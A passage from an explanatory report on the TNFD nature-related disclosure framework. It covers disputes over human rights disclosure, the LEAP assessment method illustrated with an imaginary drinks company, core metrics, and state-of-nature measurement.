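The pressure probably had some effect. The first draft did not mention human rights, according to the May 2022 letter. The third, in November 2022, added an item on how a company engaged "stakeholders, including rights-holders", and Rainforest Action Network attributed the addition to the criticism. The fourth referred only to "affected stakeholders". In 2023 the Forest Peoples Programme, which works with Indigenous Peoples on land rights, asked for a new governance disclosure on human rights, labelled C. The final text includes one, though not in the organisation's wording. The TNFD made concessions on human rights and lobbying, where it could add a disclosure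 without changing the materiality test, but none that would have required every company to report its impacts.

The dispute continued after publication. In Forests & Finance's *Complaint to UNEP on TNFD* (2024), ten groups accused the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), a TNFD founder, of breaching its own policies by supporting a framework built around companies' profitability. UNEP registered the case on 17 December 2024, according to its *Supporting the Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures (TNFD)* (2024). It had dismissed the complaint by July 2025, when the groups used BankTrack's *UN Environment Programme fails to investigate its role in the TNFD greenwashing* (2025) to ask it to reverse that decision.

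### What companies should report under Governance C

Governance C is the TNFD's main disclosure on people, and it gives priority to Indigenous Peoples, Local Communities and affected stakeholders. The TNFD recommends that a company report:

- its commitments under international standards, including the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights;
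- how it checks for human rights problems, and how it monitors and remedies any harm, including through its own complaints procedures;
- how it governs lobbying on nature, its main positions and, where relevant, its main lobbying activities;
- any open or recently concluded nature-related cases against it before National Contact Points, the government offices that hear complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies;
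- whom it engaged, how it identified them, what the engagement was for and what came of it;
- how it obtained free, prior and informed consent, meaning a community's agreement to a project, given without pressure, before the project begins and with the facts in hand.

The company can also publish the share of its material or sensitive locations where it has active engagement with these groups.

Two of these recommendations bring in information that the company doesn't control. It can't decide whether someone files an OECD complaint, and the TNFD expects it to disclose the case whether or not it matters to investors. The company should also confirm that the people it engaged have agreed with its description of them and of how it identified them. But that confirmation need not cover its account of the results, which a company and a community are more likely to disagree about.

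The TNFD's recommended wording is weaker on consent. It covers how a company obtained consent but doesn't explicitly cover a refusal. The Forest Peoples Programme had stressed that a community can withhold consent, attach conditions to it or withdraw it later. Global Canopy, another of the TNFD's founders, has published a call for companies to disclose whether they sought and obtained consent. Under the TNFD's wording, a mining company that a community has turned away could describe its meetings with the community without stating the outcome. The company should report the results of its engagement, so omitting the refusal would be poor reporting, but asking directly whether consent was refused would make the omission easier to spot.

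The Forest Peoples Programme had also wanted companies to publish the human rights harms they had identified and the share of complaints they had remedied to the satisfaction of those affected. But none of the three main disclosures under metrics and targets mentions human rights, so a company can describe its procedures for protecting people in detail without disclosing how many people it has harmed.

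### Is the flexible choice justified?

The best argument for letting companies use either approach is that they operate under different laws. The European Union's reporting rules require double materiality, while other jurisdictions follow the ISSB's investor test. If the TNFD had allowed only the investor test, companies in the EU would have needed a separate account of their impacts. Requiring double materiality would have made companies elsewhere go beyond their regulators' requirements, and fewer might have volunteered. Goldner said at the launch that the TNFD had worked for two years to stay consistent with the EU's rules.

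Flexibility affects only what a company reports, not what it assesses, so the cement company's managers should learn about the snail even if their investors don't. The managers might then decide to spare part of the hill, but an outsider couldn't know whether they had considered it.

One argument against letting companies choose which test to apply is that their reports become hard to compare. Suppose two cement companies each destroy the only habitat of a species. One applies only the financial test and leaves the loss out, while the other applies both tests and reports it. The second company's report looks worse, although the two did the same damage. Each company should state which test it used, but readers still can't tell what the first one omitted. If its report mentions no harm, there may have been none, or the harm may have cost the company nothing. The TNFD's co-chairs presented the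 recommendations as a way to give investors "clear, comparable and consistent information", which is hard to achieve when companies use different tests. Companies also have a reason to avoid the broader test, since using it can make their reports look worse.

These problems are smaller where a regulator sets the test, since companies can no longer choose which one to use. They are greatest where no regulator has acted and environmental law is weak, because the financial test is then the default and companies are least likely to lose money for the harm they cause.

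Some critics doubt that fuller reports would change much. The September 2022 letter quotes researchers at University College London who found that climate disclosures had not yet materially affected investment decisions at most financial institutions. According to Forests & Finance, a committee of British MPs concluded in January 2024 that more data would not stop the financing of deforestation overseas unless a law required financial firms to check their clients. These doubts apply to impact reporting as well as financial reporting, at least if only investors are expected to act on the reports.

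The TNFD could have narrowed the gap, without settling the dispute over materiality, by adding more disclosures that apply whichever materiality test a company uses. It already has such disclosures for sensitive locations and OECD cases, and it could have added a full list of grievances. The cement company would then have had to report any complaint from a conservation group about the quarry, even if it was certain that the snail would never cost it anything.

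## How does the LEAP assessment work?

LEAP is the method the TNFD recommends for working out what a company should report about nature. It has four phases: Locate, Evaluate, Assess and Prepare. A company first finds where its business interacts with nature, then works out how it depends on and affects nature in those places. It then assesses the resulting risks and opportunities, and decides how to respond and what to publish.

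### Why nature needed a method

The TCFD never issued an assessment process as detailed as LEAP. It published guidance on scenario analysis and on fitting climate into ordinary risk management, but it could assume companies knew roughly where to look. A company can calculate much of its own carbon footprint from its fuel and electricity bills, and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard older than the TCFD, explains how to add up the results.

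Nature leaves fewer traces in a company's accounts. A water bill doesn't show whether the river is drying up, and an invoice for sugar doesn't show which field it came from. The TNFD wrote in its foreword to UN SSE's *Model Guidance on Nature-related Financial Disclosures* (2025), a template for stock exchanges, that most companies poorly understand their dependencies on nature and the resulting risks. The 14 recommended disclosures would not have solved this, because a company that had never looked for dependencies could truthfully report under Strategy A that it had identified none. The same could happen in any field where companies don't yet know where to look, including frontier AI.

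The TNFD's *Guidance on the identification and assessment of nature related issues* sets out LEAP for assessment teams in organisations of any size or sector. The team's work lays the basis for a report, but an organisation can also use LEAP without publishing anything. The TNFD drew on earlier methods, including the Natural Capital Protocol, which helps businesses measure and value their relationship with nature. LEAP is optional, so a company can follow the TNFD's recommendations using a different method.

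### Scoping

Before the first phase, the team decides what to examine. It uses what managers already know about the business to form a working hypothesis about where the important issues are likely to be. It then agrees with senior management on the time, money, skills and data available. The resulting assessment plan later helps the company meet the TNFD's general requirement to explain its scope.

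In this worked example, the imaginary drinks company has 12 bottling plants, including the one on the drought-prone river, and buys sugar from farms in several countries. All its figures are invented. Its team expects water to be the main issue, followed by sugar, and decides to assess the plants and the sugar this year and packaging next year.

A poor hypothesis can distort the rest of the assessment. If nobody on the team thinks of the mines that supply the aluminium for the company's cans, the team won't examine them in the later phases. A bank has a further difficulty, because most of its contact with nature is through the companies it finances. It starts with its loans and investments by sector and region, and may not know where its borrowers' sites are.

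### Locate

Each LEAP phase has four components, labelled here as in the 2023 guidance. The last column of each table matches the output by subject to the recommended disclosures that can use it.

| Component | Input | Work | Output | Feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1: Span of the business | Site lists and purchase records | List activities by sector, geography and place in the value chain | Map of operations and suppliers | Strategy D, Risk management A(i) and A(ii) |
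| L2: Screening | The L1 map and sector ratings | Flag activities with potentially moderate or high dependencies or impacts | Shortlist of activities | Risk management A(i) and A(ii) |
| L3: Contact with nature | Site coordinates and ecosystem maps | Match the company's sites and shortlisted activities with the ecosystems around them | List of sites and ecosystems | Strategy D |
| L4: Sensitive locations | The L3 list and maps of sensitive areas | Check each place against the TNFD's criteria | List of sensitive locations | Strategy D |

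For L2, the drinks company can use ENCORE, a free database that rates how strongly different business activities depend on nature and affect it. These ratings describe a typical business in a sector, so the team also checks its own water meters and finds that five of the 12 plants use a lot of water.

In L3, the team identifies the biome and the specific ecosystem at each place. TNFD's *Guidance on biomes* (2023) describes biomes as types of ecosystem, such as tropical rainforest, that occur in different parts of the world. Knowing the biome helps the team choose what to look for, because ecosystems such as peat bogs and coral reefs degrade in different ways.

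The seven plants that use less water stay in the assessment because, in L4, a company checks all its own sites for sensitive locations. In its value chain, it checks only the shortlisted activities. A small warehouse might use almost no water and still be on the edge of a nesting site.

### Sensitive and priority locations

A location is sensitive if it meets at least one of the TNFD's five criteria:

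- It is important for biodiversity, including particular species. A nature reserve would qualify.
- Its ecosystems have high integrity, meaning that their structure, species and natural processes are largely intact.
- The integrity of its ecosystems is declining rapidly.
- It has high physical water risks, such as scarcity, flooding or poor water quality.
- It is important for providing ecosystem services, including benefits to Indigenous Peoples, Local Communities and other stakeholders. An example is a mangrove forest that shelters a fishing village from storms.

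A forest is sensitive under the second criterion if it is untouched, because there is much to lose, and under the third if it is being cleared quickly, because the loss is already under way.

Companies have to turn these criteria into tests, and their choices affect the results. For water, many use the World Resources Institute's Aqueduct maps, which rate an area's water stress as high when demand reaches 40% of the renewable supply. A company that set its own threshold at 80% would count fewer of the same sites as sensitive. Readers therefore need to know the threshold as well as the number of sensitive sites.

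The drinks company uses the 40% threshold and finds that two of its five water-intensive plants are in water-stressed catchments. A catchment is the area of land that drains into a river. None of the 12 plants meets any of the other criteria.

A material location is one where the company has a material dependency, impact, risk or opportunity. Priority locations include every place that is material, sensitive or both. Once the drinks company has finished the Assess phase, its list might look like this:

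| Site | Sensitive? | Material? | Priority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| River plant | Yes, water stress | Yes, drought could stop production | Yes |
| Reservoir plant | Yes, water stress | No, a city reservoir provides a reliable supply | Yes |
| Canal plant | No | Yes, stricter pollution rules would require a $25 million treatment works | Yes |
| The other nine plants | No | No | No |

The company would have missed the reservoir plant if it had listed only material locations, and the canal plant if it had listed only sensitive ones. It can't finish the list during the Locate phase, because it doesn't yet know which issues are material.

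### Evaluate

In the second phase, the team works out what the company needs from nature in each place and what it does to nature there.

| Component | Input | Work | Output | Feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: Assets, services and impact drivers | Locations and activities from Locate | List the parts of nature involved, what they provide and how the business puts pressure on them | Inventory for each location | Strategy A |
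| E2: Dependencies and impacts | The E1 inventory | Trace how each activity relies on nature or changes it | List of dependencies and impacts | Strategy A |
| E3: Measurement | Site data and ecological surveys | Measure the size of each dependency and the severity of each impact | Figures for each location | Metrics and targets B |
| E4: Impact materiality | The E3 figures | Decide which impacts are significant for nature or people | List of material impacts | Strategy A, Metrics and targets B |

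At the river plant, the environmental asset is the river. It provides two services, supplying clean water and diluting the plant's waste water. The company's impact drivers, the ways it puts pressure on the river, are pumping and discharging waste. In E2 the team works out how these drivers affect the river and its services. Pumping lowers the river in summer, which leaves less water for the plant and everyone else, and the remaining water is dirtier because the waste is less diluted.

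The choice of measurement can change the conclusion. If the plant takes 4% of the river's flow over the year but 30% in the driest month, a team that looks only at the annual figure could miss the risk of serious damage. An impact may be severe because it does a lot of harm, spreads widely or is hard to reverse, so the team also needs to know whether the river recovers each winter. Choosing measurements that work for both a river and a forest is much harder.

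A company's neighbours may know things that aren't in any database, such as which wells ran dry last August. The TNFD's *Assessment guidance* treats engagement with Indigenous Peoples, Local Communities and other affected people as a critical part of any assessment, and the TNFD has published a separate guide to this engagement. The company can also use what it learns, and a description of how it engaged people, in its Governance C disclosure.

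E4 is for companies that apply the impact test. Suppose the pumping leaves 400 households short of water each summer. A company that uses only the financial test would still measure the shortage in E3, but could leave it out of its report unless the shortage also creates a material risk for the company.

### Assess

The third phase turns dependencies and impacts into business risks and opportunities.

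| Component | Input | Work | Output | Feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: Identification | Dependencies and impacts from Evaluate | Ask how each could cost or benefit the company | List of risks and opportunities | Strategy A |
| A2: Existing controls | Risk registers, insurance and site procedures | Check what the company already does and what it should change | List of controls and gaps | Risk management B and C |
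| A3: Measurement and ranking | The A1 and A2 lists, and financial data | Estimate likelihood and size, then rank | Ranked list with figures | Risk management A(i) and A(ii), Metrics and targets A |
| A4: Financial materiality | The A3 ranking | Decide which items could influence investors | List of material risks and opportunities | Strategy A and D |

The drinks company identifies two main risks at the river plant. Drought could stop production, which is a physical risk, and the water authority could cut the plant's permit, which is a transition risk. In A2, the team finds that the plant has insurance against fire and flood but not drought.

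For A3, the team estimates that a drought would stop the plant for 30 days. The plant earns $2 million a day, and the team puts the chance of a stoppage at 10% a year. The expected loss is the cost of a stoppage multiplied by its probability:

30 days × $2 million a day × 0.10 = $6 million a year

This calculation expresses the river risk in the same terms as the risk of a fire or a strike, so the finance department can compare them. It also makes the river risk look small, because the expected loss is less than 1% of the plant's annual earnings of $730 million.

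### What the $6 million leaves out

The $6 million annual loss is an average. In nine years out of ten the company would lose nothing, and in the other it would lose $60 million, about 8% of the plant's annual earnings. If the chance stays at 10% and each year is independent, there is a 65% chance of at least one stoppage within ten years. A lender who wants to know whether the company could survive a bad year needs the $60 million figure.

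The estimate also depends on the accuracy of its inputs. If the 10% comes from past rainfall, it will be too low for a river that farms and the plant itself are steadily draining. With a 20% chance and a stoppage of 60 days, the expected loss is $24 million, four times as much. A reader could not tell from the original figure that such assumptions were plausible.

The company has also calculated the loss for one plant in isolation. If the city reservoir fills from the same rains as the river, one drought could stop both water-stressed plants. The team rated the reservoir plant as safe because the city had never run short of water, but it might in a longer drought.

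Other costs continue after the plant restarts. Shops may give the company's shelf space to a rival, or the authority may permanently cut the water permit. The permit cut is a separate risk and needs its own estimate, because it could close the plant for good even in a wet year.

The largest omission is the harm to other people and to the river. The 400 households' dry wells add nothing to the $6 million unless they lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a protest. A company that looks only at this figure may choose a solution that makes the harm worse. For example, a deep borehole could remove almost all of the company's expected loss while draining the groundwater that feeds the river and the wells. This would look like a success in the Assess results, and the team would see the harm only if it repeated Evaluate.

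The TNFD recommends ranking risks by other criteria alongside likelihood and magnitude, such as how quickly a risk could materialise. These criteria help with sudden shocks, but companies still need to report harm separately from financial loss.

### Prepare

In the last phase, the company decides how to respond and what to publish.

| Component | Input | Work | Output | Feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
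| P1: Strategy and resources | Material issues from Evaluate and Assess | Choose actions and fund them | Plan and budget | Strategy B, Risk management B |
| P2: Targets | The P1 plan and baseline figures | Set targets and decide how to track them | Targets with dates and measures | Metrics and targets C |
| P3: Reporting | Outputs of all the earlier components | Decide what to disclose | Draft disclosures | All 14 disclosures |
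| P4: Presentation | The P3 draft | Decide where and how to publish it | Published report | All 14 disclosures |

The plan should follow the order under Strategy B, which puts avoiding harm first and restoration last. The drinks company might move its most water-intensive product to a plant with plenty of water, repair leaks, and pay to restore a wetland upstream. The borehole wouldn't qualify because it doesn't avoid or reduce any harm.

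A sensible target would limit water use in the driest month. If the company promised only to cut its annual use by 20%, it could make the whole cut in winter, when the river has enough water, and keep pumping at the same rate in August. The TNFD and the Science Based Targets Network, which develops methods for setting environmental targets, have written joint guidance on this step.

Companies report only at the end of the assessment, so much of it is never published. Months of work on the river plant might become two paragraphs and a row in a table. Readers can judge how good the work was only if the company also describes its method under risk management, including the thresholds it used and where it relied on estimates.

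LEAP contributes less to some of the other disclosures. Governance A and B concern how the board and management oversee nature-related issues, which a company can describe without studying particular ecosystems. Strategy C, on resilience, requires scenario analysis in addition to LEAP, and the TNFD has a separate guide for that.

### Early trials

Kirin Holdings, a Japanese brewer and soft drinks company, published one of the first LEAP assessments in its *Environmental Report 2022*, a few months after the TNFD released its first draft. Kirin tried the method on tea estates in Sri Lanka that supply its bottled tea, Gogo no Kocha. The product uses about a quarter of the Sri Lankan tea that Japan imports, so Kirin could not easily switch suppliers.

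The estates are in highlands where rivers begin, in a region known for its rare species. Heavy rain can wash away the soil the tea needs, while fertiliser and pesticides can pollute water that other people use. Kirin therefore had a dependency that was hard to replace, in a place where farming could also do damage. It responded by continuing to help estates earn certification from the Rainforest Alliance, which sets environmental and labour standards for farms, and by protecting springs on their land.

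Kirin's trial shows that a company can follow LEAP through to a plan for one ingredient from one country. But Kirin had worked with Sri Lankan estates since 2013 and already knew where they were, so the trial was a weak test of LEAP's main purpose, which is to help companies find places and problems they don't know about.

The TNFD counts more than 240 organisations that pilot-tested drafts of LEAP. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), an association of large companies, ran one of the bigger pilots with the accounting firm PwC UK. According to WBCSD, 23 of its members took part between September 2022 and June 2023. They started with the second draft and were using the fourth by the end. Their testing helped the TNFD improve the method, but because the method changed twice in those ten months, their experience is a poor guide to how well the final version works.

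Companies have continued to adapt the method since then. Altiorem's *Putting TNFD to work*, a summary of research on early adopters, describes flexible use of LEAP and data tools. WWF-UK's *Suggested Guidance* (2024) adapts LEAP for nature-based projects and starts with guiding questions for scoping. This flexibility makes LEAP useful to more organisations, but it also means two companies can both claim to have used it when one surveyed its rivers and the other looked up its sector in a database.

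### The October 2026 version

SustainabilityOnline's *The Sustainability Brief* (2026) describes the October 2026 revision of LEAP as the first major update since 2023. The four phases seem likely to last, because ISO, the international standards body, has proposed a LEAP standard with the same structure.

The new topics that Miljö & Utveckling mentions matter at different points in an assessment:

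- Environmental crime affects Locate and Assess. If the drinks company's sugar comes from illegally cleared land, it may be buying from a supplier that the authorities could shut down.
- Invasive species are one of the main causes of nature loss, so they belong in Evaluate. A company can spread them without polluting anything, for instance when a ship carries foreign mussels in its ballast water.
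- The state of nature is also a matter for Evaluate. A company can measure the pressure it creates, such as the water it pumps, without knowing the condition of the river. Both figures are necessary to tell whether the pumping does damage.

The third topic is probably the most important for the quality of assessments, because companies find it much easier to measure their own activities than the ecosystems around them. Nature Positive's *Landmark State of Nature Indicators and Metrics launched* describes indicators and metrics that the Nature Positive Initiative launched for the same purpose on 13 October 2026. Better metrics may help companies with E3, but companies still have to know where their suppliers are and pay someone to take the measurements.

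### Where the process breaks down

The first obstacle is often supplier data. The drinks company knows the coordinates of its plants, but it buys sugar from a trader who mixes the harvests of thousands of farms. If the trader discloses only the country, the team can't complete L3 or L4 for sugar. It can use national averages, but the farms that grow the company's sugar may differ greatly from the average. A company may have to accept what the trader offers unless it is a large enough customer to demand better records.

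Ciftci and Pollard (2026), in *Nature Scenario Analysis in Practice*, concluded that a lack of data may no longer prevent sophisticated analysis of value chains and specific locations. They started from 478 TNFD reports and selected 29 of the stronger ones that included nature scenarios, so their conclusion is probably too optimistic for the average company. Companies also still need people who can find and interpret the data. Ciftci and Pollard call in-house capability a critical gap, which they saw consultants and academics helping to fill.

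Ciftci and Pollard also urge caution about relying on aggregated or global data. A global map might give one score to a catchment of 10,000 square kilometres, although the springs at the top never fail and the river at the bottom runs dry every August. The map can then show water stress at a site that has none, which wastes a site visit. Missing real stress is a more serious error, because the team may drop the site and never look at it again.

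Cost is a particular problem for smaller companies. The TNFD, the UN Development Programme and the conservation technology organisation Conservation X Labs have acknowledged that limited resources and expertise can make LEAP hard for them to apply. The three organisations set up a competition for cheaper and simpler tools, with a shared prize of $100,000. The competition attracted more than 380 applications, according to Conservation X Labs' *Nature Intelligence for Business Grand Challenge Announces 12 Finalists* (2026). Fair Trade USA, one of the finalists, is developing a low-tech version of LEAP for farming businesses, while others are automating parts of the assessment. Automation could make Locate much cheaper, because much of that phase involves comparing coordinates with maps. It can help less with Evaluate where local data, such as measurements of a nearby river, have never been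 collected.

That difference in cost gives companies a reason to stop after Locate, when they have a map and a list of sensitive sites that can look like a finished assessment. The Business Times reports that in a National University of Singapore study of 700 Asia-Pacific companies, 82% disclosed nature-related issues but only 51% identified nature as material. The researchers thought that many companies might be acknowledging nature without yet judging it significant to their business. This could result from shallow assessments or from thorough ones that found little, and many of these companies may never have used LEAP.

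Others complete the paperwork for all four phases without letting it affect their decisions. Ciftci and Pollard studied scenario analyses and found that too many companies restated existing goals, as if repurposing old activities to meet a new reporting requirement, and that companies did not always clearly connect their insights to management decisions. Scenario analysis is only one part of the work, but the same can happen in the Prepare phase if a company describes the projects it already had.

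Stopping after Locate has a more predictable effect on the report. The drinks company would name the river plant and the reservoir plant, because both are in water-stressed catchments. It would not mention that the river plant takes 30% of the river in the driest month, or that 400 households run short of water. It would also leave out the canal plant, because a map of sensitive areas would not have led the team there.

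## How is nature measured without a common unit?

A company that has worked through LEAP's Evaluate phase has figures for each site, such as cubic metres of water, tonnes of waste and hectares of habitat, but it can't add them together. In climate reports, companies can convert greenhouse gases to a common unit because all the gases trap heat in the same atmosphere. Over a century, a tonne of methane traps about as much heat as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a company counts it as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

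Even carbon dioxide equivalent depends on the time period chosen. Over 20 years, a tonne of methane is equivalent to about 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide. But companies generally use a 100-year period, so their totals are comparable.

Different kinds of damage to nature, such as draining a bog, overfishing a bay and wiping out a species of frog, have no single effect in common that could be used to convert one into another. How many hectares of bog one frog species is worth depends on what people value, so more research wouldn't settle the question.

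A total can mislead even when every figure is in the same unit. Suppose the imaginary drinks company takes 600,000 cubic metres of water a year at its river plant and 900,000 at its reservoir plant, both in water-stressed areas. It then moves some production from the reservoir plant to the river plant, which shifts 200,000 cubic metres of its yearly water use to the river. The company's total is still 1.5 million cubic metres, but the river is lower and more of the neighbours' wells run dry.

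### The core global metrics

In an early survey, the TNFD found more than 3,000 nature-related metrics in use, many of them defining similar things differently. It wanted a short list that most companies could report every year, that investors could compare and that auditors could eventually check. It settled on 14 core global metrics for companies in every sector:

| Subject | What the company reports | Unit |
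|---|---|---|
| Spatial footprint | Area it controls or manages, has disturbed and has restored | km² |
| Change in use of land, freshwater or ocean | Area changed, conserved or restored, and sustainably managed | km² |
| Soil pollution | Pollutants released, by type | Tonnes |
| Wastewater | Volume discharged, with concentrations of key pollutants | m³ |
| Waste | Hazardous and other waste, and what happens to it | Tonnes |
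| Plastic | Weight used or sold, and how much packaging is reusable or recyclable | Tonnes |
| Air pollution | Pollutants other than greenhouse gases, by type | Tonnes |
| Water from areas of scarcity | Volume withdrawn and consumed | m³ |
| High-risk natural commodities | Amount sourced, by type, and how much comes from certified or sustainably managed sources | Tonnes |
| Transition risk | Assets, liabilities, revenue and expenses vulnerable to it | Money |
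| Physical risk | Assets, liabilities, revenue and expenses vulnerable to it | Money |
| Penalties | Significant fines and litigation over harm to nature | Money |
| Investment | Spending on nature-related opportunities | Money |
| Beneficial products | Revenue from products that demonstrably benefit nature | Money |

For greenhouse gases, the TNFD refers companies to the ISSB's climate standard. It also publishes core metrics for particular sectors and a longer list of additional metrics that companies can use where relevant.

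The TNFD groups the first nine metrics under "dependencies and impacts", but they all measure pressures, meaning what a company takes, releases or occupies. An almond grower that relies on wild bees could report all nine without mentioning bees. The TNFD gives the area of crops pollinated only as an example of an additional metric that such a company might report.

The other five metrics are all expressed in money, but they mostly measure what nature could cost or earn the company. They are also harder to compare than they look, because the TNFD doesn't prescribe how to calculate them. For physical risk at the river plant, the drinks company might report all $730 million of the plant's annual earnings as vulnerable, or only the $60 million it would lose in a single drought.

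### Report or explain

The core metrics follow a "comply or explain" rule. A company reports each one or publishes a short statement saying why it hasn't. The TNFD accepts two kinds of explanation:

- The metric isn't relevant or material to the company. A software firm might say this about soil pollution.
- The metric is relevant and material, but the company can't report it because it lacks a method or the data, or because the information is commercially sensitive. The company should then explain how it plans to deal with the problem in future reports.

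This rule suits a new subject because a company can start with a few metrics and readers still learn what is missing. If the drinks company can't trace its sugar, it can say so and give a date by which it expects to know more.

Commercial sensitivity is the weak point in the rule that lets companies leave out a metric if they explain why. The TNFD lists it as a reason in the annex that sets out the metrics, but the main guidance mentions only problems with methods and data. Those problems can shrink as methods improve, but a company can call a figure sensitive every year, and outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the figure. In its response to the 2023 draft, the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI, 2023) supported the rule but asked the TNFD to clarify the criteria behind it, including how it relates to materiality.

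The rule doesn't apply to three further indicators, which the TNFD left as placeholders because they had no widely accepted metrics:

- measures to prevent the accidental introduction of invasive species;
- the condition of ecosystems;
- the extinction risk of species.

The TNFD encourages companies to report on these three metrics where possible, but companies can leave them out without explanation. Two of the three measure the state of nature, so a company can comply fully without disclosing whether nature is better or worse off where it operates.

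### How often companies use the metrics

In a 2025 survey for its status report, the TNFD asked companies and financial institutions which metrics they found feasible to report. The 169 responses show a large gap between measuring a company's own activities and measuring nature:

| Metric | Feasible or very feasible |
|---|---|
| Waste | 83% |
| Water from areas of scarcity | 77% |
| Wastewater | 77% |
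| Ecosystem condition (placeholder) | 43% |
| Species extinction risk (placeholder) | 39% |
| Measures against invasive species (placeholder) | 27% |

These figures are probably too high for companies in general, because organisations that answer a TNFD survey are likely to know more about nature reporting than most.

Published reports show a similar gap. The TNFD compared three datasets, the largest covering 16,885 companies. Depending on the dataset, between 45% and 64% of companies reported the most common metric, and 2% or fewer reported the least common. Companies often already measure their waste, water use and air pollution, because the law requires it in many sectors. The TNFD says that few yet report their spatial footprint or land-use change, although satellite mapping and similar tools are making both easier to measure.

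The high figures therefore aren't good evidence that the TNFD changed what companies report. A factory that has published its waste tonnage for 20 years would count as using a core metric even if nobody there had heard of the taskforce. Still, by March 2026 ISSB staff saw enough emerging use of the core metrics to ask whether to name the TNFD as a source of guidance.

Measures of living things are much rarer. In a Lund University study of the world's largest companies with a major impact on biodiversity, only 9% used biodiversity indicators (Sustainability Online, *Fewer than one in ten major companies use biodiversity indicators*, 2026).

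Many figures for supply chains are also estimates. The TNFD lets companies start with averages for a sector or country, but warns that these can't separate strong performers from weak ones. If the drinks company persuades its sugar farmers to halve their pesticide use, a figure based on the national average will barely move. An investor also can't reliably compare that figure with a rival's measurements from actual farms.

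### Mean species abundance

An index can express the state of nature as a single number. Mean species abundance, which the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL uses in its GLOBIO model, compares the wildlife in a place with what would live there without human disturbance. A score of 1 means the original species are as abundant as they would naturally be, and 0 means they have all gone.

Take a meadow with three original species. One is as common as it would naturally be, one has fallen to half its natural numbers and one has disappeared. The score is the average:

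(1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.5

A second meadow where all three species have fallen by half also scores 0.5, although it hasn't lost any of them.

To include the size of a place, companies multiply the change in the score by the area affected. Suppose one company clears a nearly intact forest for a plantation, and another ploughs up pasture that had already lost most of its wildlife:

| | Forest | Pasture |
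|---|---|---|
| Area | 1,000 hectares | 3,500 hectares |
| Score before | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Score after | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fall in score | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Area × fall | 700 | 700 |

Both companies report a loss of 700, equivalent to removing all the original wildlife from 700 untouched hectares. But the forest may have taken centuries to grow and may contain species that live nowhere else, while the pasture might recover within a few decades if the farmer stopped ploughing.

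The index gives no extra weight to rare species. If the imaginary cement company quarries the only hill where a certain snail lives and the snail goes extinct, the company's score falls by the same amount as it would if the snail lived on every hill in the country.

A single number also makes it easy to offset one place against another. A company could clear the forest, restore 3,500 hectares of pasture from 0.2 to 0.4 and claim no net loss. The TNFD advises companies to report positive and negative impacts separately, so a report that followed this advice would show both the clearance and the restoration.

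The index is most useful for deciding where to look. A bank with 5,000 borrowers can't survey all their sites, but it can estimate a score for each borrower from data on land use and other pressures, then examine the 50 borrowers with the worst scores. These estimates are based on what usually happens to wildlife under such pressures, so they can be wrong about a particular site and are a poor basis for judging whether one borrower manages its land better than another.

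The TNFD didn't choose this index or any other to measure the state of nature. It concluded that no single metric captures every relevant dimension and that experts had not yet reached a consensus.

### Measuring the state of nature

The TNFD left this gap for others to fill. The Nature Positive Initiative, a coalition of conservation groups, business and finance bodies and standard setters, took on much of the work. Its *Draft Measurement Guidance Executive Summary* (2026) uses the TNFD's definition of the state of nature, which has four parts. For a wetland upstream of the drinks company's river plant, they might look like this:

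- Extent: the wetland has shrunk from 100 hectares to 90.
- Condition: the remaining water contains less oxygen, and reeds are dying back.
- Population size: the number of breeding pairs of herons has fallen from 40 to 25.
- Extinction risk: a rare newt that breeds there is closer to dying out.

A company can't convert any of these measures into another. If it digs a new pond, the wetland's extent might return to 100 hectares while the newt still disappears.

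Twenty-nine companies tested draft metrics for land at more than 50 sites in 23 countries between May and October 2025, according to the Nature Positive Initiative's *Insights from piloting the draft terrestrial State of Nature Metrics*. The Initiative paired each participant with a partner from one of its core organisations, so the trials can't show how well a company would manage without expert help.

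A final consultation followed in February 2026. The Nature Positive Initiative's *Consultation Brief State of Nature Metrics* (2026) presented the new metrics as a complement to existing ones for pressures and companies' responses. Companies need both kinds because pumping figures alone don't show whether the wetland is healthy, and a survey alone wouldn't show how much of its decline was due to the drinks company rather than farms upstream or a dry year.

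The finished set that Nature Positive launched in October 2026 gives the TNFD's placeholders something to point to, but companies may still have a lot of choice over how to measure each part. Clark (2026), in *Overcoming limitations in selection guidelines for state-of-nature metrics in corporate assessments*, reviewed eight frameworks and tools two months before the launch. Recent frameworks had begun to standardise which aspects of nature companies should measure, but Clark found three problems with the guidance on choosing a specific metric:

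- The frameworks define the criteria for a good metric inconsistently.
- There is too little evidence on how well individual metrics meet those criteria.
- The guidance lacks clear steps that lead a company to a suitable metric.

A company with this much freedom has a reason to choose whatever is easiest to monitor. A mining company restoring a site could count birds, which are easy to see and often return soon after trees are planted, and ignore soil fungi and frogs, which may take far longer. Its count would be accurate, and its report would show a recovery even if the fungi and frogs had not returned. To judge whether the choice was fair, a reader would need to know which other species the company could have counted and why it left them out.

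Companies can also report facts about a site that show little about how nature there is changing. According to Altiorem's *Discussion paper on the state of nature measurement*, disclosures often include species at risk and protected areas near a company's operations. A list of ten threatened species near a mine could stay the same for years while all ten declined.

The reported loss also depends on the baseline. The TNFD recommends reporting against a clear baseline where possible. A company that buys a field the year after someone else cleared the forest on it can report no loss if its baseline is the purchase date, but would report a severe loss if its baseline were the original forest.

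These choices matter most when a company wants to advertise its results. The Nature Positive Initiative's draft guidance explains how to take the measurements but not how to use them to support a claim to be "nature positive". In November 2026, Armoudian, Hogg and Robbie were still asking in *A global push to become 'nature positive' is growing* whether progress towards that goal could be measured.

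### Publishing locations

Under Strategy D, a company that has identified its priority locations, for example through LEAP, should publish a list or map of them. It should also explain how it defined sensitive locations, which data it used, how precise the locations are and why it grouped any of them.

The TNFD doesn't set a fixed scale. It recommends that companies break the information down "to the extent possible" and become more precise as their data improve. They may group similar sites in the same area, and they need to include value chain locations only "where possible".

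For the drinks company, the scale determines what a reader can learn:

| What it publishes | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The country | Check national laws and average rainfall |
| The catchment | Look up water stress, drought forecasts and other large water users |
| The coordinates | Compare the plant with satellite images, find its neighbours and ask them about their wells |

An investor could make good use of catchment-level data, but someone who wants to know which company is draining their well needs the exact site.

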